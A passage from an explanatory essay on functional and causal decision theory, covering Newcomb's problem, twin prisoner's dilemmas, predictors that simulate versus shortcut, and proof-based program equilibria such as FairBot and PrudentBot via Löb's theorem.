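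Even if Schweizer is right in general, the observer has less freedom in a decision problem. If the component's output controls the machine that fills the opaque box, the machine must respond to a medium voltage in some way, and its response determines which grouping affects your winnings. Demski adds that anyone who thinks minds are computations already needs facts about which computation is running, for example to say whether an organism is suffering. MacAskill's argument would therefore also be a problem for many views other than FDT, including the view that you might be the predictor's simulation.

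### Twins in two notations

An agent also has to be able to find out that another process matches it. Another of the essay's readers gave a proof for a simple case. Twins play a prisoner's dilemma, one from a red room and the other from a blue room. The first twin's program is in the programming language C. The second twin's is in "c", an invented language that is the same as C except that capital and small letters have swapped roles. The twin in the red room supposes that its procedure outputs "cooperate", and reasons as follows:

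1. Some sequence of computing steps leads from its situation to "cooperate".
2. If you exchange the words "red" and "blue" throughout that sequence, each step is still legitimate. The same program would therefore also cooperate in the blue room.
3. Translating a program from C into c never changes what it does. The twin in the blue room therefore cooperates.

If it starts from "defect" instead, the same reasoning shows that both twins defect. Both do better if both cooperate, so it cooperates.

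The second step assumes that the program treats the two colours alike. If the code included the instruction "defect if the room is red", swapping the colour words would produce a different program. The proof would then fail, as it should, because the twins' choices wouldn't match.

The reader's general idea is that two processes count as the same if knowing one's output helps you work out the other's. This test isn't much use for calculators, because you can add 2 and 2 faster than you can compare two circuits. But an agent that is still deciding doesn't yet know its own output, so it can treat both possible outputs as open and see what follows from each. Under this test, an accidental match with the economy would do no harm unless you could derive something about the economy from your own choice.

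Learning that you will one-box also helps you guess whether you have a gene for two-boxing, so the idea needs a restriction. The reader answered that the twin case relies on proof rather than statistical correlation. That separates the twin from the gene, but it would also exclude most real predictors, since nobody can prove that a friend's judgement of you follows your reasoning.

### Pragmatic FDT

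The July 2026 reply to Bentham's Bulldog makes do with probable matches. Its version of the theory, pragmatic FDT, doesn't define when two algorithms are the same. It treats them as equivalent if you can construct a relabelling that turns one into the other. Let f be your procedure and g some process elsewhere. A relabelling φ pairs f's inputs with g's inputs and f's outputs with g's outputs, so that

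g(φ(x)) = φ(f(x))

for every input x that it covers. For MacAskill's calculators, φ leaves the inputs alone and changes the sign of the output. It needn't cover everything the two processes do. Against a twin, all you need is that "cooperate" goes with "cooperate" and "defect" with "defect".

The agent first calculates the expected payoff of the act that CDT recommends. It then searches for relabellings that probably hold between its procedure and some part of the world. For each relabelling φ, it looks for the best output, assuming that the other process will respond as φ specifies with probability p and be unaffected by the agent with probability 1 − p. If the best of these outputs has a higher expected payoff than CDT's act, the agent chooses it. Otherwise it does what CDT recommends.

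Suppose an agent facing Newcomb's problem assumes that the predictor has foreseen its default choice of two-boxing. Two-boxing, which CDT recommends, is then worth $1,000. One-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000, so the agent takes one box if p is above 0.001.

The comparison can go wrong if the agent starts out more optimistic. An agent that thought the box equally likely to be full or empty would value CDT's act at $501,000, and would need p to be above 0.002. An agent that was 99.95% sure the box was full would value CDT's act at $1,000,500, which no plan for one-boxing could beat. This looks like a slip in the recipe, which values the default as if the predictor certainly weren't tracking the agent. If the agent uses p to value both acts, one-boxing is better by

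p × $1,000,000 − $1,000

however full it expected the box to be.

The evidence for a relabelling can be strong or weak. An exact copy hardly needs checking. The evidence is nearly as strong for the same code on another machine, though a hardware fault or timing difference could break the match. Two sorting programs may always produce the same list but use different methods. Two negotiators from the same culture may respond alike only to a low offer. When you can't look inside a process, you can try to find an input for which its output differs from your procedure's.

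Relabelling matters less here than it seems to. Pairing "one box" with "lacks the gene" gives a relabelling that fits 99.9% of the players in Bentham's Bulldog's example, but pragmatic FDT rules it out because nobody has seen the gene change with a person's decision. The simulation and the gene test therefore differ in the evidence that their results vary with the decision, while φ only translates between notations.

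Pragmatic FDT gives a similarly practical answer to the example of the US economy, which is that nobody has proposed a plausible relabelling between a brain and the economy that an agent could use. MacAskill could reply that he was asking what would follow if such a relabelling existed, whether or not anybody had found it. Pragmatic FDT makes the recommendation depend on what the agent can find, so two agents in the same situation may rationally choose differently because one is better at searching. That seems acceptable for a theory that guides agents with limited abilities, though it would be strange if the question were whether the contents of the box really depend on your choice.

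### From nationality to simulation

MacAskill's remaining objection is that FDT draws a sharp line between predictors and mere regularities, when there is no such line in the world. He starts with a physical condition S, similar to the smoking lesion, which makes people inclined to one-box and also leads to money in their opaque boxes. In this case, FDT recommends two-boxing. Now suppose S leads to the money because a person checks for S and fills the boxes of those who have it. MacAskill presumes that FDT's followers will want to one-box, since there is now a predictor, and asks why adding this person should matter so much when she might barely understand what she is doing.

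Heighn replies that an agent following FDT should still two-box, because a person who only looks at S is no different from the eye-colour predictor. This reading of FDT is correct, and it answers the objection about the go-between.

This doesn't answer MacAskill's second version, in which S gradually becomes more complicated until it is a full predictor. Heighn again replies that how much S resembles an agent is irrelevant. But we can restate the series in terms of dependence. At first, the predictor knows only that you are Scottish and that Scots tend to one-box. She then learns that green is your favourite colour, so she can paint the transparent box green and expect you to struggle to leave it. Next she becomes a shrewd judge of character, and finally she simulates you in full. FDT recommends two-boxing at the beginning and one-boxing at the end, so it must switch somewhere in between.

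Demski replies that a tiny change can reverse the recommendation of any theory that compares expected values, for example when one act is worth 1 and another 0.999. CDT's advice can also flip after a small adjustment to a coin that decides which of two causal arrangements you are in.

Demski also doubts that dependence is completely absent even when the predictor relies on nationality. Suppose you are a Scot, and you two-box because of a fairy tale that 10% of Scots read as children. If your procedure had led you to one-box, the other readers might have one-boxed too. That could have changed the predictor's view of Scots, though a shift of 10% probably wouldn't have been enough.

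Weighting by probability lets us put such cases on one scale. Let p be the chance that the prediction would follow your decision. The values of p below are only illustrations:

| Predictor | p | Advantage of one-boxing if the opaque box may hold $1,000,000 | Advantage if it may hold $3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses nationality alone | 0 | −$1,000 | −$1,000 |
| Uses nationality, and some Scots reason as you do | 0.01 | $9,000 | −$970 |
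| Shrewd judge | 0.3 | $299,000 | −$100 |
| Rough simulation | 0.9 | $899,000 | $1,700 |
| Exact simulation | 1 | $999,000 | $2,000 |

The pragmatic FDT paper accepts that the recommendation switches along such a series, and expects it to switch back for an agent clever enough to tell whether it is inside the simulation. Against the shrewd judge, the paper expects an agent usually to two-box and the judge to predict this correctly. That fits the table when $3,000 is at stake, but it is hard to reconcile with the theory's weighting at Newcomb's usual stakes, where two-boxing would be right only if the judge had less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of following your decision.

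Weighting does remove one kind of discontinuity. The advantage of one-boxing rises smoothly with p, passing through zero at p = 0.001, instead of jumping from −$1,000 to $999,000 at the point where the predictor starts to count as running your algorithm. The better choice still switches from two-boxing to one-boxing at p = 0.001, but a mistake near that point costs almost nothing. If p is 0.0011, for example, two-boxing loses you $100 in expectation.

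But this smoothness comes from your ignorance of how the predictor works. Suppose you know everything about a series of 1,000 deterministic models. The first uses only your nationality, and each later one replaces a little more guesswork with a working model of your reasoning. For each model, you can ask whether its forecast would have been different if you had reasoned your way to the other choice. If that question always has an answer, the leap returns, because p is 0 up to some model, perhaps the 612th, and 1 from then on.

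CDT's recommendations can also change abruptly. Suppose pulling a lever fills a box by way of a wire, and somebody shaves the wire away atom by atom. At some point the current will stop and CDT will no longer recommend pulling the lever. This doesn't trouble anyone, because we can point out that the lever no longer fills the box. A defender of FDT can likewise say that the 611th model didn't follow your decision and the 612th does. That is a fair answer if the test is what the model would have done had you reasoned differently, since the two models really do differ in that respect.

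For some intermediate models, the question may have no answer, because there are several equally good ways to imagine you reasoning differently, and the forecast changes with your reasoning in only some of them. An agent could still assign p = 0.5 to such a model and continue the calculation. That number would look like a probability, but no further investigation of the predictor could move it towards 0 or 1, so weighting would only obscure MacAskill's problem for these models, not solve it.

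## Whether a procedure can be predicted without running it

Models of a person can range from one based on nationality to a full simulation, which suggests that a predictor could be nearly perfect without simulating the person fully. Aaronson and Neal doubt this. If they are right, every near-perfect predictor runs a copy of the person she predicts, so you might be the simulation whenever you face one, and CDT could recommend one-boxing in every such case. If not, a predictor could be almost always right without creating a copy that you might be.

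### The most erratic players

Neal expects a predictor who sorts people into categories to improve as she adds categories, but only up to a point. Once her measurements include the strength of individual synapses, each person is unlike anyone in her data, and general patterns stop helping. She then has to know how a brain works and calculate what this one will do. Neal thinks the predictor would need to simulate the person's thoughts and the room in detail to reach 99.99% accuracy, because a choice can depend on whether an old memory happens to surface or a pencil lead breaks. Neal had already called simulation "the only plausible mechanism for accurate prediction" in 2006.

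Aaronson calls predicting which box you take "you-complete", meaning that anyone who could do it could predict everything else about you. A commenter objected that the predictor only has to forecast this one choice, which may depend on a small part of your brain. Aaronson repeated that your choice could depend on anything you know. Another commenter doubted this, arguing that people have too little computing power to make a choice depend on just anything.

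The commenters have the stronger argument. You could base your decision on a summer camp, but that doesn't mean you will, and someone who settled on a rule years ago probably won't. The first commenter added that if Aaronson's argument became famous, the predictor would only have to check whether you knew and accepted it.

Neal's version is more careful because it requires the predictor to be accurate across many people, including erratic ones. Suppose she is always right about people with settled views but has only a 50% chance of being right about people who let a stray memory decide. She can then be right 99.99% of the time only if no more than one person in 5,000 is erratic. If there are more, she needs a way to follow their thoughts to reach that accuracy. But if you know that your views are settled, she may be able to predict you almost perfectly without simulating you.

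The claim that prediction requires a simulation is plausible only for near-perfect prediction of people. Aaronson's *PHYS771 Lecture 18* describes a simple program that guessed which of two keys a person would press next. It was right between 70% and 80% of the time, and Aaronson couldn't beat it even though he knew how it worked. One student did hold it to exactly 50%. Pressing keys is unlike a considered choice about a million dollars, but 70% is well above the accuracy at which EDT and CDT start to conflict.

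Even a simulation might not be accurate enough. If brains obeyed classical physics, the predictor could in principle measure every molecule as precisely as she liked. Quantum physics rules out a perfect copy, because nobody can duplicate an unknown quantum state without disturbing it. Neal thinks coarser measurements could probably produce a conscious being much like the person measured, but that some people's simulations would have a significant chance of choosing differently from them.

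This problem doesn't arise with computer programs. Anyone with access to an AI program on an ordinary digital computer can copy its exact state, run the copy on a faster machine in the same artificial surroundings, and learn its choice before the original decides. Neal doesn't count this as the standard Newcomb problem, which is about people. But programs also provide the clearest examples of prediction without simulation, because a predictor can read their code.

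### Shortcuts and their limits

Suppose a program in front of the two boxes starts from zero, adds each whole number from 1 to n in turn, and takes one box if the total is even. If n is a billion, the program performs a billion additions before it chooses, but the predictor can calculate the total with the formula n(n + 1)/2. She knows the formula is right by induction. It correctly gives zero before any additions, and if the total after k additions is k(k + 1)/2, then adding k + 1 makes it (k + 1)(k + 2)/2, which is what the formula gives for k + 1.

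The formula gives 500,000,000,500,000,000, which is even, so she fills the opaque box. She is certain to be right, but nothing in her calculation corresponds to the program's billion steps, so it would be hard to argue that the program might be running inside it. The simulation argument therefore gives the program no reason to take one box, but FDT gives it a reason, because her formula computes the same function as the loop.

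No method can find such shortcuts for every program. Suppose somebody claims that a program called Shortcut can read the code of any program that finishes within a million steps and correctly predict its choice in at most half a million steps. You could write a program called Contrary that runs Shortcut on its own code and does the opposite of what Shortcut predicts. Contrary needs only a few more steps than Shortcut, so it finishes well within a million steps, and Shortcut's prediction is wrong. Alan Turing used a closely related argument in 1936 to show that no program can determine, for every program, whether that program will ever stop.

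This objection does not apply to a predictor that runs each program for the full million steps. A version of Contrary built from it would need more than a million steps, and the predictor is only supposed to be right about programs that finish within a million. Any method that is right about every program finishing within N steps must take roughly N steps on some of them, so on those programs it can be little faster than running them.

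Aaronson compared predicting you to telling whether a program will stop (the halting problem), but the comparison supports less than he wanted. The halting problem is unsolvable only for methods that must work for every program, including ones written to defeat them. A predictor only has to be right about the people who play, and none of them has a copy of her computer. When someone at the lecture asked what would happen if you consulted a perfect simulation of yourself and then did the opposite, Aaronson replied that the predictor would fail if you had a copy of her machine, but that you don't.

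### Programs that compare or simulate

In Newcomb's problem, we can hold the payoffs fixed while changing how the predictor works. In a program game, where each program can read the other's code, the method of prediction can change both players' payoffs. Four programs for the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 2 show this.

The simplest is CliqueBot, which cooperates only with code identical to its own. J. V. Howard and Preston McAfee each described such a program in the 1980s, and Moshe Tennenholtz presented it again in 2004 as an example of a "program equilibrium", a pair of programs where neither player would gain by replacing their own. If your opponent submits CliqueBot, you get 3 by submitting it too and at most 2 by submitting anything else, because it then defects. But two CliqueBots will defect against each other if one has an added comment, and *Robust Cooperation in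 the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) compares a population of such programs to a war between incompatible cliques.

A natural remedy is to judge the opponent's code by what it does instead of how it looks. Suppose a program simulates its opponent playing against it, then copies the opponent's move. It cooperates with a program that always cooperates and defects against one that always defects. But two of these programs would simulate each other forever, so there would be no payoffs to compare.

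You could stop the regress by having the program cooperate after ten levels of simulation. Each level would then run slightly different code, with one fewer level left. An opponent that reads the code could cooperate with the nine-level version and defect against the ten-level one. The ten-level program's simulation would show the opponent cooperating, so the program would cooperate and get 0, while the opponent got 5.

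Oesterheld's solution, published in 2019, is εGroundedFairBot, whose small probability ε of cooperating outright stops the regress. The opponent sees the same code at every level, so it can't behave well only in the simulations. Against a program that always defects, εGroundedFairBot cooperates with probability ε, so the defector's expected payoff is

5ε + 2(1 − ε) = 2 + 3ε

If ε is at most 1/3, defecting is worth no more than cooperating, which is worth 3. At ε = 0.05, for example, defecting is worth 2.15.

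More subtle opponents do no better. Suppose you submit a program that defects with probability q when it faces this code, and its random choices in the simulation are independent of those in the real game. εGroundedFairBot defects only if it runs the simulation and sees you defect, which has probability (1 − ε)q. Your expected payoff works out as

3 − q(1 − 3ε)

If ε is below 1/3, any chance of defecting lowers your expected payoff. Even causal decision theory (CDT) can accept this reasoning, because your choice of program causes the other program to behave differently. In a twin prisoner's dilemma, neither player's choice has a causal effect on the other's.

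*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* studies programs that use their opponents' code only by running it. It shows that, without a shared source of random numbers, these programs can't sustain every outcome that programs that compare the text of their code can. Which outcomes they can sustain also depends on how the programs are designed. In one of the paper's games, programs in the style of εGroundedFairBot can't sustain a certain outcome if they draw their random numbers separately, but the players can reach it if one of them submits a program that ignores its opponent and always makes the same move.

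### Cooperation by proof

The fourth program, FairBot, searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and never runs the opponent. The proof must be in Peano arithmetic, a standard system of axioms for whole numbers. FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof and defects otherwise. As long as Peano arithmetic proves only true statements, no opponent can defect against FairBot while FairBot cooperates.

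The outcome is less obvious when FairBot meets another FairBot. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent. Vladimir Slepnev first showed that they cooperate, using a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. By this theorem, if a system like Peano arithmetic can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" for some sentence P, it can also prove P.

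Let P be "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) explains why P meets the condition of Löb's theorem. If a proof of P exists, it satisfies the test in FairBot's code, so FairBot cooperates and P is true. One can prove this implication in arithmetic from FairBot's code, without knowing whether a proof of P exists. By Löb's theorem, P then has a proof, so the search finds it and both programs cooperate.

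This can look like a trick, so it helps to see how the theorem works:

1. Logicians can construct a sentence L that refers to itself and amounts to "if L is provable, then P is true".
2. Suppose L is provable. Arithmetic can check the proof, so it can also prove that L is provable.
3. From L and the fact that L is provable, it can prove P.
4. By the theorem's condition, if P is provable then P is true. So if L is provable, P is true.
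5. Step 4 is what L states, so we have now proved L.
6. Since L is provable, P is true by step 4.

Arithmetic can carry out all of these steps itself, so it proves P. We trust arithmetic to prove only truths, but it usually can't prove the condition, that a given sentence is true if it is provable. If P is a contradiction, for instance, proving the condition would amount to arithmetic proving its own consistency. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, points out that Löb's theorem would then imply that arithmetic is inconsistent. This result is Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. FairBot's code makes the condition provable by turning any proof of cooperation into cooperation.

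Barasz and colleagues repeat the argument for two different implementations, so the programs don't need to be copies. Let A be "the first cooperates" and B be "the second cooperates". If A is provable then B is true, and if B is provable then A is true. So if "A and B" is provable, both are true, and Löb's theorem gives a proof of "A and B". The programs can be written in different programming languages, and can even use different systems of axioms if the systems have enough in common.

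FairBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates, which earns it a payoff of 3 when defecting would earn 5. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot searches for this second proof in a slightly stronger system, Peano arithmetic plus an axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent. Without that axiom, it couldn't prove that FairBot defects against the constant defector, because it couldn't rule out that Peano arithmetic falsely proves that the defector cooperates.

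Here is what each program gets, with ε at 0.05:

| Program | Against an exact copy | Against a copy with a comment added | Against a constant defector | Against a constant cooperator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | 3 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Simulates and copies | Never finishes | Never finishes | 2 | 3 |
| εGroundedFairBot | 3 | 3 | 1.9 | 3 |
| FairBot | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| PrudentBot | 3 | 3 | 2 | 5 |

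FairBot, as described, might search forever for a proof. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Andrew Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for programs that consider only proofs up to some length k. Two of these bounded FairBots cooperate with each other if k is large enough.

Two programs that search for proofs about each other can each predict the other's output with certainty without running it. Suppose each program searches proofs of up to 1,000 characters from an alphabet of 50. There are about 10^1699 strings of that length, so a proof that recorded every step of the other program's search could not fit into 1,000 characters. The proof they do find is short because it relies on the structure of the code.

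*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) checks this kind of reasoning by computer. It proves in the proof-checking language Lean that DupocBot, a bounded program that defects unless it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate, cooperates with itself and cannot be exploited. It also settles several open problems that Critch and two coauthors posed in 2022, and refutes one of their examples.

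These results count against any general claim that reliable prediction requires simulation, but they apply only in a limited way to people. Nobody has a person's source code, and a person's choice may not have a structure that allows a short proof. Aaronson and Neal could still be right that a near-perfect predictor of people would have to simulate at least some of them.

### An agent that simulates its predictor

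If a predictor can foresee your choice with much less work than you put into making it, you may be able to compute her prediction yourself, and doing so can cost you nearly a million dollars. Gary Drescher raised this problem, known as "agent simulates predictor", and Slepnev gave a formal version in 2011.

Suppose a program with a very fast computer faces Newcomb's problem, and its predictor has only a slow one. She can't run the program, but she has read its code. Before choosing, the program runs her whole procedure and works out whether she filled the opaque box. It treats her prediction as fixed and takes both boxes whatever the prediction was, because that always pays $1,000 more. The predictor can work this out in a few lines of reasoning without knowing what her own prediction will be, so she leaves the opaque box empty and the program gets $1,000. With a slower computer, the program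 might have had to reason about how her prediction depends on its choice instead of running her procedure. It might then have taken only the opaque box and gotten $1,000,000.

*agents that can predict their newcomb predictor*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, compares two formal cases. In both, the agent searches for proofs that one of its acts leads to a payoff, starting with the highest payoff, and performs the first act for which it finds such a proof. The predictor searches for a proof of what the agent will do.

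In the successful case, the predictor searches through all proofs in Peano arithmetic. The agent considers only proofs up to a certain length, but it uses ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which are strong enough to show that whatever Peano arithmetic proves is true. The agent can therefore give a short proof that it will one-box if and only if the predictor can prove that it will, which implies that one-boxing leads to $1,000,000. The agent finds no proof that two-boxing leads to $1,001,000, so it takes one box, and the predictor fills that box.

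The other case swaps the two methods. The agent can now search long enough to reproduce the predictor's calculation, and whatever the predictor has done, the agent proves that two-boxing gets it $1,000 more than one-boxing. The predictor has a short proof that the agent will two-box. She predicts correctly in both cases, but the agent gets $1,000,000 in the first and $1,000 in the second.

This comparison doesn't isolate computing power, because the swap also changes the axioms. In the second case, the agent can't prove that the predictor's axioms are consistent, so it has no proof that her predictions are reliable. One commenter suggested that two-boxing might then be correct, but still found it worrying that the agent proves one-boxing would leave it with nothing and never proves that one-boxing would lead to the million.

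The problem also arises in games without boxes. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes a game of Slepnev's in which a person and a powerful program each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets that many dollars. Otherwise they both get nothing. The person can't simulate the program but knows that it can simulate her, so she writes 9. The program predicts this and writes 1, since anything higher would earn it nothing. The program therefore gets $8 less than the person, even though it is the better predictor.

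A program that always wrote 5 would do better against a person who knew this, because she would write 5 too. But if the other person wrote 9 anyway, both would get nothing. In Newcomb's problem, the program has a safer remedy. Even on a fast computer, it can decide to take one box while it knows only how the predictor would respond to each choice, and wait until afterwards to calculate her actual prediction.

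### Why you can't outrun your copy

An exact copy can't be the slow predictor. Suppose a deterministic program takes T steps to choose, and part of its procedure is to run its copy, in the same situation, to the end. The copy also takes T steps, so the original needs T steps for the simulation and at least one more to use the result, which contradicts the assumption that it takes only T. A program that tries this never finishes, like the two programs that simulate each other.

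The same limit applies when a predictor simulates you in full. Her procedure includes every step of yours, so you can't run all of it within your own deliberation. Only a predictor who uses a shortcut or a rough model can have a procedure short enough for you to run. Running and predicting therefore differ, but the difference affects your choice only if you can compute her prediction and use it before you choose.

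Two FairBots can prove each other's choices without running each other. Whether an agent can do this depends on its design. Soares and Fallenstein describe one that searches for proofs about payoffs, as the agents in the two formal cases do. If it could prove that it would not choose an option, it could also prove that choosing that option led to the best possible outcome, since anything follows from a false supposition. It would then choose that option, contradicting the first proof. So if arithmetic is consistent, the agent can't find such a proof, and it can't foresee its own choice or that of an exact copy.

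Other programs can predict their copy's choice and do worse as a result. One such program defects as soon as it proves what its opponent will do, whichever move that is, and cooperates if it finds no proof. Let P be "this program defects against its copy". If P is provable, the program will find a proof and defect, so P is true. By Löb's theorem, P is therefore provable, and both copies defect. They get 2 each, whereas two FairBots get 3 each by the same theorem.

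Like the agent that simulates its predictor, each of these copies works out the other party's choice and then treats it as fixed, even though that choice depends on how the copy responds to it. A faster computer gives an agent more opportunities to make this mistake against a predictor who uses shortcuts, but two copies with equal computing power can make it too.
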